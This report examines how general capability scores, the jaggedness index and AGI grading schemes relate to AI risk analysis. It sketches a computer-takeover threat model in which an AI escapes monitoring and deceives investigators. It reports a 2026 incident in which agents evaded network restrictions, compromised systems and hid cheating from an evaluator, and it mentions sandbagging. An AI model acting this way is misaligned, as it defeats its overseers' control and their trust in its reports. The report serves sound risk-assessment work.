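# Uneven AI Abilities and the Limits of General Capability Scores in Risk Analysis

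## Background: capability scores and threat models

A general capability score is a single number or level that sums up how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs across many tests. Developers report these scores when they release a system, and researchers and policymakers use them to track the field's progress. Some people also treat them as a rough measure of danger, reasoning that a more capable system could do more harm.

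An AI system can outperform experts at some kinds of work and do worse than ordinary people at others, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. Catastrophic harm tends to depend on particular abilities. How much anyone can infer about risk from a general score therefore depends on how the score relates to the abilities behind it and on what the harm would require.

### Benchmarks, scores and abilities

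A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe it as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", the abstract thing its makers want to measure. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if an answer equals the reference answer.

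A capability, or ability, is what a system can reliably do when someone gives it a task and suitable tools. Nobody observes a capability directly, so analysts infer it from scores, which can be poor evidence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists ways this inference goes wrong. A model may have seen the test questions in its training data and memorised the answers. The answer key may contain mistakes. Changes that shouldn't matter, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift a score drastically.

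Scores can also be too low. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on testing practice from an industry body of AI developers, advises evaluators to check whether a weak result reflects a real limit, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. Results also depend on background conditions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says include the system's tools, settings and computing budget. Trying to bring out the most a system can do, through prompting, tools or extra training, is called elicitation.

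Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports a claim about what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result does not predict performance on large numbers. They reviewed 445 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks. Only 53.4% offered any evidence for the benchmark's validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review gives little reason to assume that a benchmark is valid, though newer ones may do better.

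The psychologist Samuel Messick put forward an influential account of validity in 1989. As *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) summarises it, validity depends on support for the link from a measurement to a particular interpretation and use, so it is not a property of the test alone. On this account, a score could be good evidence for choosing a coding assistant but weak evidence for judging whether the same model could help with a cyberattack.

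Test designers also have a standard formula for the relation between ability and success, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, take as their starting point for AI. The chance that a system succeeds at a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. With a = 1, a system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is two units above the difficulty, it succeeds about 88% of the time, and if it is two units below, about 12%. A benchmark percentage depends on both θ and b, so harder questions lower it even when the system has not changed.

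Combining many scores into one requires further choices. The simplest method is an average. A system that scores 90 on a planning test, 90 on a hacking test and 30 on a persuasion test averages 70, as does one that scores 70 on all three. Someone also has to decide which tests to include and how much each one counts. In a footnote to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) concede that defining a model's "average capabilities" would involve many such judgement calls.

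Statistical methods derive the weights from the data instead. Researchers use factor analysis and related techniques to look for a few underlying dimensions that account for much of the variation in scores across many models and tests. If one dimension accounts for most of it, they can report a model's position on that dimension as its general capability. The dimension may represent something else, however. When Kearns analysed results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor in the standard analysis appeared to be a proxy for model size. With either method, the final number leaves out the capability profile, which is the system's separate scores on a list of abilities.

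### Threat models and prerequisites

A threat model describes, step by step, how a particular harm could come about. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a European Union document for developers of general-purpose AI, calls this process "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. The analyst specifies the pathways through which a risk might materialise, rather than claiming only that "a very capable AI might be dangerous", and can then ask which abilities the harm would require.

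Suppose an AI system running on its developers' own machines, under monitoring, tries to gain lasting control of computers against their wishes. To get out, it first has to find a flaw in the surrounding software and exploit it without setting off an alarm. It then needs somewhere to run. It could break into other machines or rent them, but renting takes money and often an identity check. People may notice strange traffic or bills, so it may have to convince some of them that nothing is wrong. It has to keep all of this going while defenders work to remove it.

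Shevlane and colleagues listed and defined abilities of this kind in 2023. Their definition of cyber-offence covers discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, and making good decisions once inside a network. Persuasion includes getting people to do things they would not otherwise do. Long-horizon planning means making plans with many interdependent steps and adapting them to unexpected obstacles, without relying heavily on trial and error. They also list self-proliferation, which includes breaking out of the local environment and earning money to buy computing power. They judge that the riskiest scenarios combine several of these abilities.

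An ability, at a stated level, is a prerequisite for a route to harm if the route fails without it. The level matters because writing one plausible email takes much less skill than deceiving a trained security team for a month. The route matters too, because a system that cannot pass an identity check cannot rent computers in the ordinary way but might still break into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad evidence review published that February, lists identity checks as a step that models could not yet reliably complete. It also notes that experts disagree about exactly which combination of abilities, at which levels, loss of control would require.

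Developers already look for prerequisites when they test whether a model could help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model supplies an ability whose absence would otherwise block a severe harm. If experts think that novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, developers test whether the model can get a novice through laboratory procedures. Results can differ between related abilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure.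 These results show why evidence that a model supplies one prerequisite is not enough to conclude that it supplies the next. The trial does not prove that the effect was zero, however, and newer models may help more.

What is missing also depends on the actor. CSIS compares the resources and expertise an actor already has to a partly built ladder, and the point at which the harm becomes feasible to a gate at some height above the ground. AI adds rungs to the ladder, and a state laboratory may need one or two while a novice needs nearly all of them. In the computer-takeover case, the actor is the AI system itself, so the rungs are mostly its own abilities, plus any help it can get from people or other systems.

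Parts of that case have already happened. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs meant to stay separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps, but people stopped the activity, so the agents did not gain lasting control. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents have the cyber skill for the early steps, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have kept their access while people tried to remove them.

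### Capability, disposition and deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. A system that could take over computers might never try to, or it might try but have no connection to the outside world. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, argued in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions were present in the OpenAI incident.

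Propensity, or disposition, is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The disposition that matters most here is misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users or society. CSIS points out that danger and misalignment can occur separately. An obedient model may help a malicious user carry out an attack, and a model may break rules in a clumsy attempt to be helpful.

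Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish capability from disposition mathematically. In the formula above, more capability never lowers the chance of success. A disposition can be too strong or too weak, so they replace the rising curve with a hill-shaped one, where success is likely only within a certain range. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. In experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and dispositions together predicted performance better than either did alone.

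Deployment is what the system's surroundings let it do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides it into the deployment context (the use and the setting), the affordances (the resources and openings the system has to affect the world) and the permissions (what the system is authorized to do with those affordances). An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

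These categories overlap in practice. A model's disposition to underperform on purpose looks like a missing ability in its scores. Capability can also widen what a deployment allows, as when the agents in the OpenAI incident got internet access by escaping an isolated test environment. Classifications also differ. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances and other factors as possible sources of risk, and it classes poor reliability as a propensity. The definition given earlier includes reliability in capability, since a route to harm with many steps may fail if the system can manage each step only occasionally.

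The rest of this report is about capability. Even if a system had every ability a catastrophe requires, the catastrophe might still be unlikely, because its likelihood also depends on the system's dispositions and how it is deployed. But safety would no longer rest on the system being unable to cause it.

### The question and two answers

Two systems with the same overall score might pose different risks, even if their dispositions and deployment are also the same. The system with scores of 90, 90 and 30 and the one with scores of 70, 70 and 70 are a simple example, since both average 70.

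The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments", in which developers compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe enough to release. According to the Forum, developers can use general benchmarks for this, such as tests of mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding, because these correlate strongly with performance in specialised areas. Where the correlation holds, a developer can draw conclusions about dangerous areas without testing each one exhaustively. The comparison is quick and takes few resources, and the Forum says it is usually enough to assess models well behind the leading ones.

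The other answer is that each threat needs its own list of abilities. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. To apply that rule, an evaluator needs separate scores for the model's abilities and a threat model to compare them with. CSIS similarly holds that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains as they become more intelligent.

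Much of the disagreement depends on how closely the abilities on such a list rise and fall with AI systems' other abilities.

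## What a jagged profile is and how it is measured

### Where the term comes from

Computers' abilities have never been correlated in the way people's are. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning took machines relatively little computation, while low-level perception, which people find effortless, took far more. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), begins its account of uneven AI abilities with this paradox. Moravec's division between reasoning and perception doesn't cover every case. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did well on complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which a pocket calculator does perfectly.

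The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher. The other half used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.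 Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the training. The recommendations made with AI still scored higher for coherence.

The researchers designed both assignments to be about equally complex for a consultant. They call the frontier of AI's abilities jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. However, the experiment measured consultants using GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone, so some of the drop may come from consultants trusting the model too much. The researchers also pretested the brand task to make sure GPT-4 would struggle with it. Their result shows that a consultant's ordinary work includes such tasks, but not how common they are.

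Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, credits the word "jagged" to Ethan Mollick, one of the study's co-authors, and partly credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with popularizing it. Her 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives an example that doesn't depend on how people use the model. In 2024, the best models answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

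### The unevenness in late 2026

Obvious failures have become harder to find in the best models. In April 2025 Mollick called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. He meant that these models were superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to work out where to trust them.

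In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) returned to the phrase that November after trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mollick defines AGI there as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judges that Fable "almost" meets the definition. The remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. When Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it researched 35 major works and built a website about them. Mollick checked the work, partly with other AI systems, and found no major errors. But the first version was dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had noticed none on its own.

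This is one experienced user's impression, and Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model's taste or the instructions. Still, it suggests why the unevenness has become harder to measure, since a test can easily count wrong answers but there is no answer key for whether a course is joyless. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI had passed expert baselines on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks, while people kept an advantage in areas such as staying reliable over long tasks and knowing the limits of their own knowledge.

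Toner gives several reasons why the unevenness may last. Training works especially well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and less well for something like planning an event. Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, or on relationships with colleagues. In some settings, opponents try to make the system fail. None of this rules out AI eventually becoming better than people at nearly everything. Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever abilities it lacks.

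### Choosing the abilities and the people

Morris and colleagues propose a way to quantify jagged profiles. The first step is to choose a list of abilities, and they discuss three kinds.

A cognitive list divides the mind into abilities such as reasoning, memory and attention. The leading cognitive lists have about ten to twenty main categories, few enough to show in one chart. But a high score for memory may not tell a policymaker much about what a system can do, and the list might leave out skills that people don't have. A list of practical skills, such as coding or writing, is easier to interpret but can become very long. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The last option, a list of what people use AI for, captures the impact of deployed systems but lags behind new uses, which have to become established before anyone can count them.

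Even researchers who agree on using a list of cognitive abilities divide it differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, lists ten faculties, while *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists 14 domains and 91 subskills. None of these lists starts from a threat model, so a profile could cover everything on its list and still omit an ability needed for some route to harm.

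The evaluator then needs a human baseline, which is how a group of people performs on the same tests. Morris and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Average adults are a natural comparison for everyday skills, but for cybersecurity, a comparison with expert programmers may matter more. Burnell and colleagues choose something in between, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

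The people used for comparison should take the tests under the same conditions as the AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither, which can make a model look weaker than it is. Morris and colleagues simplify by comparing a model without tools to unaided people. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. A system with a calculator could have a very different profile from the model alone, and the system's profile is usually the relevant one for a threat model.

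### From scores to a jaggedness index

Scores from different tests are not directly comparable. Getting 13 questions right on a mathematics exam and 41% of the answers right on a visual puzzle are both just numbers until someone knows how people do. Morris and colleagues therefore convert each score into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) They also cap the result:

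z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)).

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, μᵢ is the human average, σᵢ is the human standard deviation and C is the cap, for example 3. Without a cap, one superhuman result could outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score. Morris and colleagues admit that the cap is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile corresponds to a z-score of 2.3 and the 99.9th to 3.1. The full set of z-scores is the jaggedness profile.

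The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the scores in that profile:

J = √[(1/N) Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²],

where N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the model's average z-score. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below the human average on every task. It grows as the scores spread out, but it cannot exceed C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question invitational mathematics exam, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of pattern puzzles that tests visual reasoning.

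| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. That distance is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives a J of 1.50, and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, which gives 0.91. The average z-score rose from 0.49 for the older model to 1.38 for the newer one. On these figures, the newer model is better on average, and it is less jagged because it improved more on the older model's weaker task.

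Two tasks are far too few to measure how jagged either model is. Morris and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the method. They do not endorse the two benchmarks, and they leave measuring real models to later research.

A larger study would also have to account for the maximum score on each test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the top of the mathematics exam, where a perfect 15 would have raised its z-score by only 0.51, while a perfect score in visual reasoning would have raised its z-score there by 2.59. Part of the apparent smoothing may therefore come from the mathematics exam having too few hard questions. A model with perfect scores on both tests would also get z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and so a J of 0.47, despite showing no weakness on either test.

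### What the index leaves out

A model that is 2 standard deviations above the human average in persuasion and 2 below it in factuality (how reliably it says true things) has an average of 0 and a J of 2. A model with the two scores swapped has the same average and J, but the first is very good at convincing people and often wrong, while the second is accurate and unconvincing. Morris and colleagues use a persuasion spike (an ability far above the rest of the profile) with a factuality valley as an example of a distinctive risk. Only the profile can reveal this risk. J alone doesn't show the overall level either, because it is 0 both for a model 2 standard deviations above the human average on everything and for one 2 below.

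The cap removes other differences. With C set at 3, a z-score of 30 counts the same as a z-score of 3, so a model with those two scores would have a J of 0, as if it were perfectly smooth. This may not matter to someone choosing a writing assistant, but it could matter a great deal for a threat model in which the harm needs an ability far beyond any human expert's, because the capped profile cannot show whether the model has that ability. Burnell and colleagues avoid the arbitrary cap by reporting the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms, but their scale has the same kind of limit, because a system's score can't rise any further once it outperforms everyone in the sample.

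The list of abilities affects J even when the model stays the same. Suppose an evaluator tests Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine mathematics exams and one visual test, and it scores 1.99 on every exam and −1.02 on the visual test. J falls from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer could therefore make a model look less uneven by adding tests of what it already does well. Comparing J between models makes sense only if the list is the same, and even then the result depends on how finely the list divides each area.

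Unevenness within a single task disappears as well, because each task contributes only one score. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 randomly scrambled boards that it had not seen in training. But it failed on a board one move from the solution, and on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. Almost no random board is that close to finished, so the model had hardly ever seen such a board in training. An evaluator using random boards would record a near-perfect score and have no reason to suspect these failures.

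Larger models can have such gaps too. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses "jagged" for this pattern, where a model answers one prompt correctly and then confidently gives a wrong answer to one that looks almost the same. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* used the word for differences between tasks, and J measures only those differences.

### Which humans?

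Changing the human baseline can change the profile as much as changing the model. The Gemini example mixes two kinds of baseline, since Morris and colleagues treat the people who took the mathematics exam as experts but compare visual reasoning with people in general. Suppose they had used ordinary adults for both, and that these adults averaged one correct answer on the mathematics exam, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (both figures are invented). Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics would be about 8, capped at 3, and J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01, making the model look considerably more jagged even though its answers were the same.

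Whether a model scores above human level can depend on which people it is compared with. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) tested 18 language models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, on what the paper calls awareness, which includes understanding other people and judging one's own knowledge. It compared the models with 12 high-school students, who averaged 62.7, 12 PhD students, who averaged 65.8, and 12 engineers, who averaged 66.7. A model scoring 64 would be above human level if compared with the high-school students, but below it if compared with the PhD students or engineers.

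Li and colleagues also found that the best model beat all three human groups on 9 of 13 functions, while most models fell well short in self-awareness. On that function, the lowest-scoring human group was 50.6% ahead of the median model. The gap depends heavily on how they built the human baseline. They dropped two of the four self-awareness tests because these did not transfer to people, and set the baseline score on a third test at 100% after a pilot. The models may be weak in self-awareness, but the size of the gap is not a reliable measure of how weak.

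People are uneven too, and someone may be excellent at chess but hopeless at remembering names. Morris and colleagues therefore use the average of many people as the baseline. They call a model jagged, rather than smooth, if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from that average, so a model can be bad at something without being jagged if people are equally bad at it.

The average of a population has a J of 0 by construction, but most individuals do not. If two abilities were normally distributed and unrelated, about 20% of people would have a J of at least 0.91, the figure for Gemini 3 Pro, and about 3% would have at least 1.50, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If people good at one ability tended to be good at the other, with a correlation of 0.5, those shares would fall to about 7% and 0.3%. To tell whether a model is more uneven than a person, researchers would need scores from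 the same people on all the tests, rather than separate averages for each test.

Where the spread lies may also matter more than how large it is. Coey (2026) worries in *On Jaggedness* that AI might be jagged in an "alien way" that human institutions are not built to handle. Employers, examiners and security staff rely on rough assumptions about which abilities go together in people. A gap of 2 standard deviations between abilities that almost always go together would violate those assumptions much more than the same gap between unrelated abilities, but J is the same in both cases.

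## Grading AI by generality and performance

The jaggedness index measures the spread of a system's abilities but not their overall level. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a grading scheme, Levels of AGI, that covers both. It grades systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance.

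### The Levels of AGI

The scheme has two grades of generality. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels. Morris and colleagues gave the examples below in September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems, 2023 | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
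| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowdsourced human work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
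| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

There are two axes because a system can rate high on one and low on the other. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI, because they could discuss many topics and do many kinds of tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial, but replied that a model does not yet perform well enough if its code or mathematics is unreliable. AlphaFold, by contrast, predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else. On a single scale, someone would have to decide whether AlphaFold or ChatGPT was more advanced.

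A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and may do much better on some. In 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so their overall grade was Emerging. That placement is now out of date, as the later Gemini models' mathematics scores show.

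### Which tasks are missing?

Morris and colleagues did not fix the list of tasks or the share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. They also suggested that once a system passes most of a broad and growing test, its undiscovered failures will be too specialised to matter in practice. This seems reasonable when deciding whether a system is broadly useful, but less so in a threat model, where one specialised failure, such as being unable to pass an identity check, might block the harm.

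Suppose the test has 40 tasks and a system must pass 90% of them, or 36. A computer takeover would require four of the tasks: exploiting a software flaw, paying for computing power, deceiving investigators and keeping access while defenders fight back. System A is Competent at the other 36 tasks and fails these four. System B is Superhuman at these four and Competent at 32 others, and fails four unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry. Both are Competent AGIs, although only B has the abilities the takeover requires.

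If a test has N tasks and requires a system to pass a share p of them, the system can fail up to (1 − p)N. With 200 tasks and the same 90% rule, it can fail 20, which could easily include every task on a threat's list. Requiring 100% would exclude both A and B, but a system that was Superhuman at the four dangerous tasks and Competent at the rest would still get the same grade as one that was barely Competent at everything.

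The grade is therefore a lower bound on performance across most tasks, but it doesn't specify which tasks. To argue that a system is too weak to cause some harm, an analyst needs an upper bound on a particular ability, and the grade doesn't provide an upper bound on any ability.

Finer grades of generality would help only a little. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes several levels instead. These could distinguish a system that has mastered a few domains from one that has mastered many, but two equally general systems could still have mastered different domains.

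For a similar reason, the grade does not show outstanding strength in one domain. When a general system achieves a Superhuman result on a task, it counts as one pass, the same as a result that barely passes. A separate narrow system is graded in the other column of the table, so its strength has no effect on the general system's grade. AlphaFold did not raise ChatGPT's grade in 2023, even though a person could use both. If a general system can call a narrow one as a tool and the evaluator tests them together, the tool may still add only one pass.

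Morris and colleagues warned that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter for safety, for example if it learned a lot of chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics. They also recommended that developers publish each model's mixture of levels.

However, they also tied kinds of risk to the overall grade. Below Expert AGI, they expected risks to come mostly from human actions, such as misuse. They expected many of the concerns about existential risk, including AI systems deceiving their operators, to emerge at Exceptional AGI and above. The 2026 OpenAI incident fits this forecast poorly, since no person directed the agents' individual steps, including their attempt to hide cheating from an evaluator. Mollick's verdict of "almost" AGI on Claude Fable 5.2, a later model from another company, probably corresponds to around Competent or Expert. If the agents were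 no more capable overall than that, some of the behaviour expected at Exceptional appeared at least one level early. The incident is a reason not to treat a grade below Exceptional as evidence that a system won't deceive its operators, although one incident does not refute a forecast about what is most likely, and this one was far from existential.

### Reading a level as a floor

Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe worked on both the 2023 scheme and the 2026 paper that introduced the jaggedness index. In the 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues describe a level of AGI as a floor, with spikes of higher ability above it. They accept that anyone who tracked only the floor could be surprised by a spike, and they recommend tracking both.

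They give two reasons why the floor still matters for risk. First, it may provide early warning. Planning a biological attack or carrying out a cyberattack takes a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, and they expect dangerous spikes to become more likely as the floor rises. Second, a low floor limits what a spike can do. A system that is excellent at mathematics probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to have much impact. They leave open whether a Competent floor, combined with particular spikes, could bring risks that people had expected only at higher levels.

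Arguments that a system is safe because its floor is low need some care, because the 2023 rule doesn't set a true floor. It requires a system to meet the threshold on only most tasks, so a system can reach a level despite being weak at some of them, and system A is weak at exactly the tasks the takeover requires. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) has a stricter rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction, and takes the system's worst result in each. A system reaches a level only if that result meets the threshold in every family. This comes much closer to a real floor, but it still doesn't limit how strong the system's best abilities can be.

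The argument about memory and planning is plausible, but it depends on those two abilities rather than on the floor. A system could have an Emerging floor because it is bad at many things that no attack requires, and still plan well. An evaluator who wants to rely on poor planning as a safeguard should test planning. The early-warning argument depends on whether dangerous spikes follow a rising floor, an empirical question on which Morris and colleagues offer no data. They call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

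Recording a system's general minimum level of performance, along with the tasks where it does much better or falls short, does fix the main problem with grading, but mostly by replacing the grade with a capability profile. The grade is still a convenient label for how broad a system's abilities are, and it may help evaluators decide when to test again, but they have to use the profile to judge a particular threat.

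### From grades to profiles

DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework starts with a system's profile of abilities. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

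To build a profile, an evaluator gives the system a range of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The profile shows the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

A claim of generality requires strength in all ten. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on even one to struggle in at least some real situations. They describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten as matching almost anyone in it. Even then, they would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

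A system can outperform "at least half" of people on each faculty without outperforming half of people on every faculty at once. A system exactly at the median on all ten faculties outperforms a person on every one only if that person is below the median on all ten. If people's abilities on the ten faculties were unrelated, this would be true of 1 person in 1,024. If they were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would be true of 1 in 11. The problem is much smaller at the 99th percentile, where the system would outperform at least 90% of people on all ten faculties, whatever the correlations.

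Requiring a system to meet the standard in every faculty closes the loophole in the "most tasks" rule, but a smaller one remains within each faculty, because the evaluator still has to combine many tasks into one score. For example, scientific knowledge is one kind of specialist knowledge, which is one part of memory, so a system could know a dangerous amount of chemistry and still have an ordinary memory score.

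Burnell and colleagues' framework is also still a plan. The profiles they show are hypothetical, and they report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks, and that a cognitive profile cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. When checked against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim was supported only by a definition based on task performance. One person chose and scored the definitions, so this is more of an illustration than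 a test.

In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, published its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine separate scales. Level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, its experts rated the AI of November 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition, handling objects and robotic intelligence.

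No single system had that profile. The example of level 3 creativity was AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while language models were typically at level 2. The robotics rating came from delivery robots and factory machines. An analyst who read the nine ratings as one system's abilities would overestimate what any system could do alone. The experts also put the steps that AI had already achieved at the bottom of each scale and the remaining ones at the top, so the narrow range of the ratings isn't evidence that AI's abilities are even. Here too, a system needs only most aspects of a level to reach it, so language models got level 3 for language despite inventing facts and reasoning poorly.

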